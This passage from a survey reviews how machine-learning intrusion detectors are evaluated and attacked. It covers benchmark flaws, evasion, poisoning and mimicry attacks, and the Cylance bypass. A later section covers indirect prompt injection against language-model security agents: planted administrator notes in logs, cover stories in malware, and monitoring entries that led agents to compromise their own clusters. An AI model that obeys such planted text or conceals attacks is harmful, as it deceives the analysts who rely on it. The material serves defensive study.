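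A model then turns the features into a score. Kitsune, a network detector, computes 115 features for each packet and passes them to 12 autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it. After training on normal traffic, it rebuilds normal packets well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its error can serve as a score. A final autoencoder combines the errors from the other 12 into one score for the packet.

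The detector raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. A common method is to set the threshold at the highest score the trained model gives to further harmless activity, called validation data. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, point out that the false-positive rate then depends on the amount of validation data. If harmless activity stays the same, a new harmless event has a 1 in (N + 1) chance of scoring higher than all N validation events. With 9,999 validation events, a million harmless events would produce about 100 false positives, which is a lot when real attacks are rare. In one experiment, Moon and colleagues kept the model and the test data fixed and shrank only the validation data, and the median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464.

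### Known attacks and unusual behaviour

Classifiers, which learn from labelled attacks, miss different attacks than anomaly detectors do. Suppose an intruder copies customer records from a company's file server to a cloud storage service over an ordinary encrypted connection. A classifier will probably miss the theft if every theft in its training data used an old file-transfer protocol. An anomaly detector trained on the server's own traffic should flag the upload, because the server has never contacted that service before.

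But if the company backs up the server to the same service every night, the intruder can upload the records during the backup and the anomaly detector will probably miss the theft. The detector is also likely to raise a false positive when the company changes its backup provider.

### Why near-perfect scores mislead

In the standard test, researchers train the detector on one part of a labelled dataset and test it on the rest. They usually call the detection rate "recall" and the share of alerts that are true "precision". The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high. Another measure, AUC, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.

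Detectors have long achieved near-perfect scores on KDD Cup 1999, a dataset of about five million connections from a simulated US Air Force network. In 2009 Tavallaee and colleagues found that 78% of its training records and 75% of its test records were duplicates. Most of the duplicates came from a few flooding attacks, so a detector that recognised little besides floods could still score well. In a later recording from the same simulation project, Mahoney and Chan found that a packet field called "time to live" typically held 126 or 253 in attack packets and 127 or 254 in harmless ones, so a detector could separate the two without learning anything about attacks.

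The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity made the CIC-IDS datasets partly to replace this ageing material. For the 2017 version, it recorded five days of traffic on a test network. Software imitated the users, and each attack ran in a scheduled slot. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen showed in 2021 that the program that grouped packets into flows had often ended a connection too early and counted its last few packets as a separate flow. Some of these harmless-looking fragments were labelled as attacks. Correcting this and other errors changed more than 20% of the flows.

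Splitting the data at random into training and test sets causes a problem that better labels cannot fix. A password-guessing attack may produce 10,000 nearly identical flows within an hour. If researchers put a random 70% of them in the training set, the detector can recognise the other 3,000 from memory when it is tested. A random split also lets the detector train on Friday's attacks before it is tested on Tuesday's, whereas a detector in use never has examples from the future.

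### Sommer and Paxson's argument

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that the problem was more fundamental than poor data. Despite years of promising papers, operators of real networks hardly used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, while machine learning was doing well in product recommendation, character recognition and spam filtering. In those tasks, the software looks for more of what it has already seen. An anomaly detector has to find something new from examples of normal activity alone, which works only if those examples cover nearly everything normal, the "closed world" of the title.

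Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection than in many other uses of machine learning. A bad book recommendation does a shop almost no harm, and a spelling checker can repair a misread letter. A spam filter must not throw away real mail, but it can let some spam through. An intrusion detector can tolerate few errors of either kind, since a false positive uses up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Normal traffic also varies greatly from hour to hour. Even when a detector correctly finds something unusual, an analyst still has to work out whether it is malicious, a difficulty Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap.

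They advised researchers to aim at a narrow, well-defined threat and to find out why a detector gets the results it does, but did not conclude that machine learning was useless here. Their argument is strongest against a detector meant to catch any attack by flagging anything unusual. It is weaker against a classifier built to recognise a particular attack, such as password guessing, because that classifier's task is to find activity similar to its training examples.

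### The audits

Ten years later the advice had had little effect. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Every paper made at least three. In 90% of them the data was at least partly unrepresentative of the real problem, and 73% used information that a working detector would not have. They chose the papers as representative examples, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the whole field. But they gave papers the benefit of the doubt, and all 49 of the papers' authors who answered a survey agreed that their work might have at least one of the faults.

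Arp and colleagues also tested Kitsune on one of the recordings its creators had released, in which the Mirai malware spreads through a small network of computers and household devices. They compared it with a rule that counted packets in a 10-second window and flagged counts far outside the normal range. With both methods set to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the packet count caught 99.6% of the attack traffic and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The attack was so conspicuous that detecting it did not require a neural network, and all harmless traffic seemed to stop when it began. Arp and colleagues acknowledge that counting packets would probably do much worse on a busy network where the malware made up a tiny share of the traffic, so the result shows only that this recording is not evidence that Kitsune's complexity is justified.

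In another of their tests, a detector of malicious Android apps had partly learned to recognise which app store an app came from. The harmless apps came from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores, and a Google web address was among the five strongest signs that an app was harmless. When all the apps came from Google's store, the detector's recall fell from 96% to 85%.

### Testing in order of time

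In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much random splits had inflated results. They gathered 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, their estimate of the real proportion. With random splits, the detectors DREBIN and MaMaDroid had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

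The proportion of malware in the data affected scores just as much. MaMaDroid's score in the time-ordered test rose from 0.32 to 0.96 when malware made up 90% of both the training and test data. The original MaMaDroid paper reported its best score, 0.99, on data that was 86% malware.

Drift explains the fall over time. New families of malware appear and harmless apps change, while the trained model stays the same. Retraining helps, but somebody has to label the new examples. Pendlebury and colleagues tried labelling only the apps the model was least certain about, a method called active learning. They cite an estimate that an average company could label 80 apps a day, which is the basis for the last column below.

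| Share of new apps labelled | Apps labelled over two years | DREBIN's average monthly F1 | Days of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 9 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 45 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 90 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 900 |

Nine days of labelling recovers more than half of what full retraining would, and labelling more than 10% of the samples adds little. Labelling all of them would take longer than the two years the data covers. Active learning can miss a new kind of malware, because samples that the model confidently classifies as harmless never reach the person doing the labelling. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that detectors may perform unevenly over time even with retraining.

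These are phone apps, which have dates attached and exist in huge numbers. Network intrusions are rarer and harder to label, so retraining a classifier on them is likely to take more work per example.

### Provenance graphs

Much recent research has turned from network traffic to provenance graphs, which record how programs, files and network connections on a computer affect one another. In the Georgian case, such a graph would have linked a series of steps, many of them ordinary on their own: the browser downloaded a file, the file started a program, and the program read documents and contacted the drop server.

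*Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) describes two detectors of this kind. Orthrus trains on harmless activity to predict what kind of operation, such as a read or a write, connects two items in the graph. It uses file paths, command lines and internet addresses, along with the items' recent activity and neighbours. A bad prediction produces a high anomaly score. Velox makes the same prediction using only the text attached to the two items, and it did about as well with far fewer computing resources. Both detectors found all the attacks with near-perfect scores on CADETS, a recording from an exercise run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

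Bilot and Pasquier were suspicious of such good results, noting that the harmless activity in the DARPA recordings is partly synthetic and that the attacks are conspicuous. Many earlier studies had also counted everything within two steps of an attack as malicious, thousands of items in all. Bilot and Pasquier's team went through the recordings by hand and found between 41 and 123 malicious items. *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, the fuller study behind their article, rebuilt eight leading detectors and concluded that they were not viable for practical deployment. *PIDSMAKER* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) presents a common software framework, because differences in data preparation, labels and measures had made the published detectors hard to compare.

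Even with common software, what a score means depends on the scoring rule. Moon and colleagues examined 994 alerts from ThreaTrace, a detector whose precision on CADETS was measured at 94%. Only seven of the alerts (0.7%) were for items that ThreaTrace's own labels marked as part of an attack. The scoring rule counted attack items near an alert as detected and ignored false positives near an attack item, so the 994 alerts produced 12,847 correct detections.

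Moon and colleagues also found that four of the nine detectors they inspected used the test attacks to choose the final model or its threshold. They measured the effect on Orthrus and Velox with attack detection precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding at least one item from every attack with few false positives. With the same trained models, making these choices without the test labels lowered the average score by 0.16 to 0.33. Velox's average on a recording called THEIA fell from 0.76 to 0.42.

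Velox also had a programming error, which let information about the number of connections into a model that was supposed to use only text. This weakens the claim that detection doesn't need the graph. With the error fixed and the test labels withheld, the standard version of Velox averaged 0.18 on CADETS, while a version that encoded file paths differently scored 1.00. Such a large difference from one design choice, on a recording with only a few attacks, is a reason not to rank detectors by their CADETS scores.

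*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) compares four learned detectors with an allowlist, a rule that flags any program whose name or path did not appear in the training data. The final period of each of four DARPA recordings was used only for testing. At the chosen thresholds, the allowlist had the best F1 score on all four recordings. Its highest score was only 0.27, on THEIA, where Velox, one of the learned detectors, scored 0.10.

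The low scores partly reflect a strict measure that counts every process in an attack. On CADETS, 88% of Velox's alerts were true on average, but its F1 was 0.007 because it found hardly any of the attack's processes. An analyst may need only one good alert to start investigating, but would then have to reconstruct the rest of the attack largely without the detector's help.

The exception was Theseus, a larger model that Guerra and colleagues had built. On THEIA, it ranked malicious processes far better than the other learned detectors. Lowering its threshold raised its F1 from 0.25 to 0.62, well above the allowlist's, but the researchers found that threshold by trying several on the test data. THEIA's records are the most complete, with 87% of the descriptive fields filled in, against 24% for CADETS. Larger models may therefore be worth using where logs are more complete, but one recording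 is weak evidence for that.

### Logs from real companies

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five provenance detectors on logs of two real attacks, collected from customers of two commercial security services. One attack hijacked cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency. In the other, an intruder had been stealing information since before logging began, so the "normal" training data already contained the attack. The detectors' average AUC was 61% for the mining attack and 57% for the theft, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

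Results varied widely between detectors. Nodlink, which focuses on the text of command lines and file names, reached 92% and 94%, but it also produced 39,830 false positives on the one server tested for the mining attack. Orthrus averaged nine true alerts and nine false ones on the same server, few enough for a small team to check easily, but it found nothing in the theft.

Xiao and colleagues used each detector's published settings, and tuning might have improved the results. On the other hand, they found the attacks with a rule-based detector and then checked them by hand, so the test left out attacks that rules cannot find.

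Drift was much stronger on a real company machine than in the DARPA recordings. There, less than a fifth of the log entries were new for over 96% of processes. On the company machine, that was true of about 65% of processes, and for roughly another 20% every entry was new. On a machine whose activity changed daily, three of the five detectors had false-positive rates above 23% over a week without any attack. One false positive came from a user who downloaded a lot of pictures during an online meeting. Having an analyst check only one alert from each group of similar alerts cut the work by about two-thirds, but this method treats frequent activity as harmless, which could hide an attack that repeats itself.

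AUC fell by an average of 27% when a detector was trained on data from one computer and tested on another, and by 38% when the two computers ran different operating systems. A company with thousands of machines would therefore have trouble training one detector and copying it to all of them.

Language models may reduce the need for local training because they can already interpret many commands. Xiao and colleagues gave one the disguised command lines from the mining attack. It decoded them, identified a known mining script and extracted the address of the attackers' server. This was a single example using commands already under suspicion, so it gives little indication of how many false positives the model would raise on a day's ordinary commands. In *SoK*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose building provenance detection around language models that draw on organised security knowledge,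 because existing detectors still need a lot of manual work.

Old recordings are a poor test of detectors that use language models. The DARPA attacks have been public for years, and a model may have been trained on descriptions of them. Splitting the dataset by date doesn't solve this problem, so a fair test needs attacks that took place after the model's training ended.

### An attacker who cannot respond

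A recorded attack is the same every time, which makes it useful for comparing detectors and exposing weak ones. A detector that misses a recorded intruder has failed against someone who was not specifically trying to evade it. Replaying the events in their original order can also show whether alerts would reach an analyst in time. Moon and colleagues replayed one recording with a limit of ten alerts over a rolling period. Earlier alerts had already used up the limit when the attack triggered two true alerts, so the system discarded both.

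A success is harder to interpret. The allowlist did well because the recorded intruders ran programs with unfamiliar names. An intruder who knew about the rule could use only programs already on the machine, which is why Guerra and colleagues do not recommend the allowlist as a defence. A learned detector with the same score might be much harder to evade, or just as easy. Moon and colleagues added activity to recorded attacks, but they chose the additions without looking at the detector's scores, so even the altered attacks did not represent an attacker reacting to the defence.

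Events after an alert in a recording also stay the same whatever the defender does. When the Georgians blocked the drop server, the hacker sent a new email with the malware attached. Traffic recorded without the block would not contain that email, and in a replay the malware would keep sending documents to the drop server however quickly a defensive agent responded.

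## Detectors tested against attackers who adapt

Real intruders can respond to a defence, so some researchers study detectors and then try to defeat them. An adaptive attacker learns how a defence behaves and changes method to defeat it. Such an attacker can disguise the attack, corrupt the data the detector learns from, or copy the detector and practise on the copy.

### What an attacker needs

Evasion means altering an attack so that a trained detector classifies it as harmless. The attacker must control something the detector measures and know roughly which changes make the detector less likely to flag the attack. An attacker who has the model can calculate those changes, but otherwise has to guess.

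Poisoning means corrupting the data from which a detector learns. The attacker must be able to add to that data, and benefits from knowing when the detector retrains. If an anomaly detector retrains every week on a file server's traffic, an intruder already on the server could upload slightly more each week until a large theft looked normal. An attacker can also corrupt training data without trying to, as in the company logs where the thief was active before logging began.

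Probing means sending a detector many inputs and recording its verdicts, often to train a copy called a surrogate model. The attacker can then test disguises on the surrogate without setting off any alerts. Probing is easy with an antivirus program that anyone can download, but much harder with a detector that runs inside a company and shows its alerts only to analysts.

### The evasion problem

In the usual formulation, the attacker wants the smallest change that brings the score below the threshold while the attack still works. Let z be a malicious program, φ(z) the features the detector computes from it, s the score and t the threshold. The attacker looks for a modification T that solves:

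minimise the size of T, subject to s(φ(T(z))) < t and T(z) still doing what z did

The last condition is easy to meet with images. The features are the pixels, the attacker can change each one separately, and a picture with slightly altered pixels is still a picture. The condition is harder to meet with software, because an attacker may calculate that a set of features would pass as harmless and then find that no working program has exactly those features.

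*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four conditions for disguising a malicious program. The attacker must be able to make the change, and the program must still do its harmful work. The disguise must survive automatic processing, such as the removal of unused code, and look ordinary to a person who inspects it.

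Meeting these conditions has side effects. To give a malicious app a feature typical of harmless ones, the attacker may have to add all the code that the feature depends on. That code brings other features, some of which may raise the score. Attackers face similar constraints with network traffic. A thief can spread stolen data over more connections or days, but the data still has to leave the network, and every extra connection creates another record.

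Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an attacker can disguise a program successfully only if some permitted set of feature values would fool the detector. Finding such values is enough for images, where the attacker can set every pixel at will, but it may not be enough for software, where the attacker may be unable to change the program to produce those values.

Even so, their own attack on software succeeded. It targeted DREBIN, the Android malware detector that had done badly in the time-ordered tests, and the attackers knew everything about its model. They automatically copied code from harmless apps into malicious ones, placing it where it would never run. Every malicious app they managed to modify passed as harmless, though this success rate leaves out apps on which their code-analysis tool crashed. Modifying an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes.

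The same attack defeated Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that limits how much any single feature can count. DREBIN adds up the weights of the features it finds in an app. Suppose an app scores 4, any score of 0 or more counts as malicious, and the most useful harmless features subtract 1.5 each. Adding three of them brings the score to −0.5. If no feature can subtract more than 0.25, the attacker needs at least 17. But a single piece of copied code can carry many features, so adding 17 may take little more work than adding three. Counting changed features had therefore overstated Sec-SVM's robustness. The hardening also reduced detection of undisguised malware, from 90% of the malicious test apps with DREBIN to 69% with Sec-SVM.

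### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, two researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber published a method for bypassing Cylance PROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that used a neural network to classify files. They found that the model relied heavily on certain text fragments as signs that a file was harmless. An attacker could often get a malicious file classified as harmless by adding a fixed list of these fragments to the end, without rewriting the malware.

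According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the method worked on close to 90% of 384 malicious files. The analysis, the bypass and the blog post together took about a week. The researchers chose Cylance partly because its product was easy to download. They also tried to get CrowdStrike's, which was harder.

Cylance's own tests put the success rate at 50%. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a software-flaw warning from the CERT Coordination Center, puts the researchers' rate at about 85% and concludes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. Within three days of the publication, Cylance had a patch that checked for tampering, reduced the model's dependence on single features and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance said the problem was fully fixed, but the center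 expected that attackers could still manipulate the remaining features well enough to deceive the model. It based this on attacks in other fields, such as face recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files made deception harder. The Android experiments published a few months later suggest that structure is not much of an obstacle, at least for an attacker who knows the model.

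### Imitating normal activity

Attackers can use a different disguise against anomaly detectors, imitating the behaviour the detector has learned as normal. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, called this a mimicry attack and tried it on a detector named pH. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file. pH learned the short sequences of system calls that each program normally made and flagged unfamiliar ones.

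Wagner and Soto modified an existing attack script until pH no longer detected it. One technique was to pad the attack with system calls that had no useful effect, so that the harmful calls appeared only in familiar sequences. Nearly every system call could serve as padding. pH also ignored the details of each call, so opening the password file looked the same as opening any other file.

The attacker needed to know how pH worked and roughly which sequences it classed as normal. Wagner and Soto thought both were easy to find out, because the code of a popular detector will probably leak and an attacker can learn what is normal by watching the same software on another machine.

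Later detectors looked at more context, such as the point in the program from which each system call came. In response, Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues presented an automated technique for evading them in *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*. Provenance graphs provide far more context than these detectors used.

Mimicry can also evade detectors that use provenance graphs. In *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*, Goyal, Han and colleagues attacked five of these detectors with more than 100 altered attack graphs and evaded all five every time. They left the attack unchanged and surrounded it with activity copied from legitimate programs. A full provenance graph is too large to compare directly with past activity, so each detector reduces it to a summary, and enough ordinary activity can make the summary look normal. An intruder can add as much ordinary activity as they like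 from a program they control. Most of the tests used recorded data, but Goyal and colleagues also adapted the method to live attacks.

Hand-written rules are not a safe alternative. Cheng and colleagues cite an analysis which found that small changes to a command could evade many publicly shared detection rules. Cheng and colleagues also distinguish mimicry, which leaves the records accurate, from deleting or falsifying records. A detector may be able to recognise mimicry, but it can't recover an event whose record has been deleted unless other evidence points to it.

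### Misleading an agent that learns

Reinforcement-learning defenders are open to poisoning because they learn from what happens on the network. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker could poison such an agent's training without access to its model and while seeing only part of the network. The paper proposed defending against this by applying the opposite of the attacker's likely change, which requires guessing that change well.

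Some experiments let the attacker write directly into the agent's observations or rewards. *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021) argues that adding noise to observations, as attackers do with images, is unrealistic for a network. An attacker is more likely to use machines they already control to produce misleading observations. For example, an intruder might keep setting off alerts on an unimportant machine until the agent learned that responding to them brought no reward. The attacker must work out which observations would mislead the agent and find actions that produce them, much as a malware author must find a working program with the right features.

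An agent that stops learning once it leaves the simulator is safe from this kind of poisoning, but misleading observations could still cause it to make a bad decision.

### Text written for a language model

Attackers write some of the text that a language-model agent reads, and they can mislead it with plain sentences. For example, a web server's log records the address each visitor requested and the name the visitor's browser gave, and a visitor can put almost any text in either. Planting text in data to steer the model that will read it is called indirect prompt injection.

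In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested whether text planted in synthetic logs could mislead gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They assumed an attacker who had no account on the network and did not know the model's instructions. Planted orders to ignore previous instructions never got a malicious entry classified as benign, but notes written as if by a security administrator succeeded with 68% of malicious entries. When the model summarised logs, text that imitated their layout misled it in 96% of summaries, usually by making it leave out the attack or play it down.

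Telling the model that log fields were untrusted data reduced the success rate of the false administrator's notes from 68% to 15%. Restricting the model to a few fixed answers was the best defence on average, but 33% of those notes still succeeded against it. Across all tasks and kinds of text, this defence reduced the average success rate to 11.8%, from 26.6% with no defence. Two of the four kinds of text rarely worked even without a defence, so the averages understate the danger from the other two.

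More capable models also had trouble with a detailed cover story. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *ALIBI*, added text to malicious Windows programs that presented them as part of a security product, which would have good reasons to watch the screen or monitor other software. The harmful code stayed the same. They tested 35 files that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated malicious before the change, and the models gave these verdicts afterwards:

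| Model | Benign | Suspicious or unknown | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

Gemini was the oldest of the three models. Because the researchers selected the files by Gemini's original verdicts, the other two may have rated some of them only suspicious from the start. A downgrade can still help an attacker, because analysts often look at the most serious alerts first. The story worked less well on malicious Linux files, many of which resembled software for hijacking household devices and so were implausible as security products. Gemini rated 16 of the 40 Linux files as benign, and the other models rated none of them as benign.

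A prompt telling Gemini to distrust a file's claims about itself reduced its benign verdicts on the 35 Windows files from 29 to 15. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend checking such claims outside the model, for example by verifying the file's digital signature.

Controls outside the model did well in *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026). Two models examined compiled programs to work out what the code did, and text planted in the programs led them to propose an unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases. Presenting the planted text strictly as data reduced this to 15. A separate check that allowed only authorised actions blocked all 15 and approved all 40 of the analysts' own requests. When several tools displayed the same planted text, it could also pass for independent evidence. A rule that counted supporting records accepted 23 of 40 false claims, but it accepted none once it grouped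 records with the same origin.

An authorisation check can't help if the attacker wants the agent to do nothing. If a cover story deceives the model, the agent proposes no action, so the check has nothing to block.

Malware authors have begun planting text meant to manipulate the language models that analyse their code. Santos-Grueiro cites a report of macOS malware that carried fabricated system messages meant to steer a language model away from analysing it. Choi and colleagues mention a malware sample from 2025 that contained planted instructions, which the model recognised and refused. These cases are evidence of intent, but they don't show how often such attempts succeed.

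The danger is greater when an agent can change the systems it watches. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment where specially written requests left misleading entries in monitoring data. The agents managing the systems read these entries and compromised their own clusters of machines. Cleaning the data according to its expected structure blocked the attacks without harming normal performance. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) calls this a direct test of the problem and notes that much of the other evidence comes from general-purpose agents.

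Decoys can make matters worse. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that a decoy that accepts files lets an intruder leave text for the defender's model to read. Investigators can't ignore these files, because they want the intruder to leave traces there.

### Why passing a fixed test proves little

Designers usually test a defence with attacks that already exist, but a real attacker would study the defence first. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. If the designers then change the defence, the testers have to adapt the attack again.

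The paper also suggests running many attacks and counting the attacker's best result for each input. Suppose three attacks each get a different 30% of malicious files past a detector. Their average success rate is 30%, but an attacker who picks the right attack for each file gets 90% of the files through.

Two recent papers tested provenance detectors against fixed attacks rather than adaptive ones. *ProvAgent* (2026) ran the attack software that Goyal and colleagues had released, and its detector remained accurate. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) reproduced the same kind of attack with 1,000 to 5,000 added events, and its detector lost only a little accuracy. Goyal and colleagues had developed their method against older detectors, not the two tested here.

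Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban, in *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies*, also expected the older attack to struggle against newer detectors, so they built a new one, Contorter. For each malicious item in a graph, Contorter finds a similar item that the target detector confidently classifies as harmless, and copies its activity. Given the detector's model or a good surrogate, it reduced the recall of four newer detectors, including ThreaTrace and Nodlink, by an average of 59%, and in the worst case to zero. It needed about a seventh as many additions as earlier methods. Resistance to the old attack is therefore weak evidence that either of the 2026 detectors would withstand an attack designed for it.

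Even designers who try to attack their own work often fail to find its weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy worked on all of them, and the researchers concluded that testers must tailor each attack by hand. The provenance experiments support this conclusion. Goyal and colleagues ran a general-purpose attack program against StreamSpot, one of the simpler detectors, for seven days without success, while their hand-designed method always worked. Someone who had run only the general program might have concluded that StreamSpot was secure.

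Adaptive attacks have also broken defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to hold attackers' success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences were designed to keep the model focused on the user's request, one by marking trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. Existing attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search for better wording raised this to over 95%. More than 500 people also competed to break the defences, and together they succeeded in every scenario.

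Those tests involved general assistants, and the attackers had plenty of computing power, but the defences were similar to the warnings and labels that Pandey and Bhujang tried on security logs. Pandey and Bhujang fixed their planted text in advance, as did Choi and colleagues, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than the attacks in either study.

### Countermeasures

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled examples of known attacks to the training data. Pandey and Bhujang found that a model resisted crude orders to ignore previous instructions, which they link to safety training against that well-known phrase. This may be the method's best result, but the same model accepted false claims of authority. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 defences, three of which had used training on attack examples. Adversarial training makes old attacks less useful but gives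 little assurance about new ones.

A certified classifier has a mathematical guarantee that no change to its input up to a stated size can alter its output. This is much stronger than a good test result because it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Its weakness is how it measures size, because a change can exceed the stated limit and still be one that people would hardly notice. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the "Shadow Attack", which used such changes to break certified image classifiers. Software has a similar problem, since one piece of added code can change many features at once.

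Monotonic classifiers offer a more suitable guarantee for malware, because adding a feature can never lower the score. This would defeat any disguise that only adds harmless material, including the text fragments used against Cylance and the code copied into Android apps. It does nothing against an attacker who removes or replaces suspicious features. A monotonic classifier also can't treat any feature as evidence that a program is harmless, so false positives are likely to rise. For example, a legitimate backup program reads every file and sends copies elsewhere, and none of its other features could offset that suspicious behaviour.

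Ensembles combine several models in the hope that a disguise that fools one won't fool the others. The detector in *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* takes seven votes based on three views of the same graph and raises an alert when at least four agree, which may help explain its good result in the fixed test. But Goyal and colleagues evaded several detectors running together, and Cylance's product was itself an ensemble. Choi and colleagues' cover stories, written for language models, also got 10 of 39 files past Windows Defender, which doesn't interpret text as those models do, apparently because the added material disturbed its file checks. Combining detectors works best when they examine different evidence. The CERT Coordination Center recommended backing up antivirus software with checks on network traffic and email, where adding text to the end of a file might not help an attacker.

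Hiding the detector makes it harder for an attacker to calculate a disguise, though the attacker may still be able to train a surrogate. Randomisation keeps part of the detector secret even if its design leaks. For example, a network detector might examine a randomly chosen part of each packet, so an attacker who knows what normal traffic looks like still doesn't know which part to disguise. Randomisation only helps if different versions of the detector have different weaknesses. The mimicry that fooled all five provenance detectors would work just as well if the defender picked one of the five at random.

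Frequent retraining makes an attacker's knowledge of the detector outdated. Pierazzi and colleagues built their attack from a stock of useful code pieces, which they could reuse only while DREBIN's weights changed little. But an attacker who obtains the new model can rebuild the stock automatically, while the defender needs people to label new examples. Retraining on recent activity also gives an intruder more chances to poison the training data.

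### What holds real attackers back

Most of these experiments gave the attacker knowledge that few intruders have, to find out how badly a defence could fail. They don't show how often it would fail in practice. Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban note that an attacker who doesn't know which detector is running learns that a disguise has failed only after analysts can see the alert, so they assume that such an attacker can't test and refine a disguise.

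Suppose a disguise has a 30% chance of getting past a detector on each independent attempt. An attacker who can try five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. But the chance of getting through before raising any alert is still 30%, because a failed first attempt raises one. The alert helps the defender only if somebody checks it, and most alerts at a busy company are false.

Mimicry has practical difficulties too. Wagner and Soto noted that an intruder who waits for a moment when the attack will look normal may wait forever. After the attack, the hijacked program may behave oddly or have to crash, which could draw attention. Practising elsewhere is also less reliable when the target is unusual. Wagner and Soto expected the same software to behave much the same on different machines, but in the tests on company logs, detectors lost much of their accuracy when moved from one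 computer to another. Such differences between machines should also make an attacker's surrogate less accurate.

These limits do little to protect a product that anyone can buy, because an attacker can install it on a private machine and test as many disguises as they like. Only one person has to find a method that works. Skylight's method took a week of work, but until customers received the patch, even an unskilled attacker could have reused it by adding the same text to any malicious file.

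## Response agents trained in simulated networks

A recorded attack stays the same whatever a defender does, so researchers train response agents in simulated networks, where the agent's actions affect what happens next. They can run the simulation thousands of times and let the agent make mistakes that would be unacceptable in a working office or hospital.

Much of this research uses the CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) Challenges, public competitions run by TTCP, a defence research partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The first opened in August 2021 and the second in April 2022, according to *CAGE Challenge 4*, TTCP's own description of the series. Entrants submit a defensive (blue) agent, and the organisers test it in a simulator called CybORG against attacking (red) agents the organisers wrote.

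### One training run

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the network in Challenge 2, which supports a factory. The network has 13 machines in three sections. The first section has five user computers, the second has three servers and the defender's machine, and the third has the factory's operational server and three other machines. The red agent starts with full control of one user computer, and the blue agent can never remove it from there. To advance, the red agent has to find another machine, find the services running on it, exploit one of them and then raise its privileges to full control. Once it fully controls the operational server, it can disrupt the factory.

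The blue agent observes 52 bits, four for each machine, which summarise suspicious activity on the machine and how far the attacker seems to have got. It chooses one of 145 actions. Two of them, doing nothing and monitoring the whole network, need no target. The other 143 apply one of 11 operations to one of the 13 machines. "Analyse" examines a machine closely. "Remove" deletes the attacker's programs but fails if the attacker already has full control. "Restore" returns the machine to a clean state even then, but interrupts its service. The remaining eight operations set up different kinds of decoy service. Placing a decoy takes one step, and the red agent usually wastes at least two steps on it before recognising that it is fake.

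After each step, the blue agent receives a reward:

reward = −0.1 × (other users' computers under red control) − (servers under red control) − (1 if blue restores a machine) − (10 if red disrupts the operational server)

A perfect score is therefore zero. The scoring determines which intrusions the agent should learn to tolerate. Restoring a server deducts 1 point but saves 1 point a step, so it makes up for the deduction almost at once. Restoring a user's computer takes ten steps to do so, unless the attacker would have used that computer to reach a server.

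Suppose the agent sees signs of an exploit on a server. Removing the attacker carries no penalty but will fail if the attacker has already raised its privileges. Restoring the server is sure to work but loses the agent a point. Analysing the server would show whether the attacker has raised its privileges, but would give the attacker another step.

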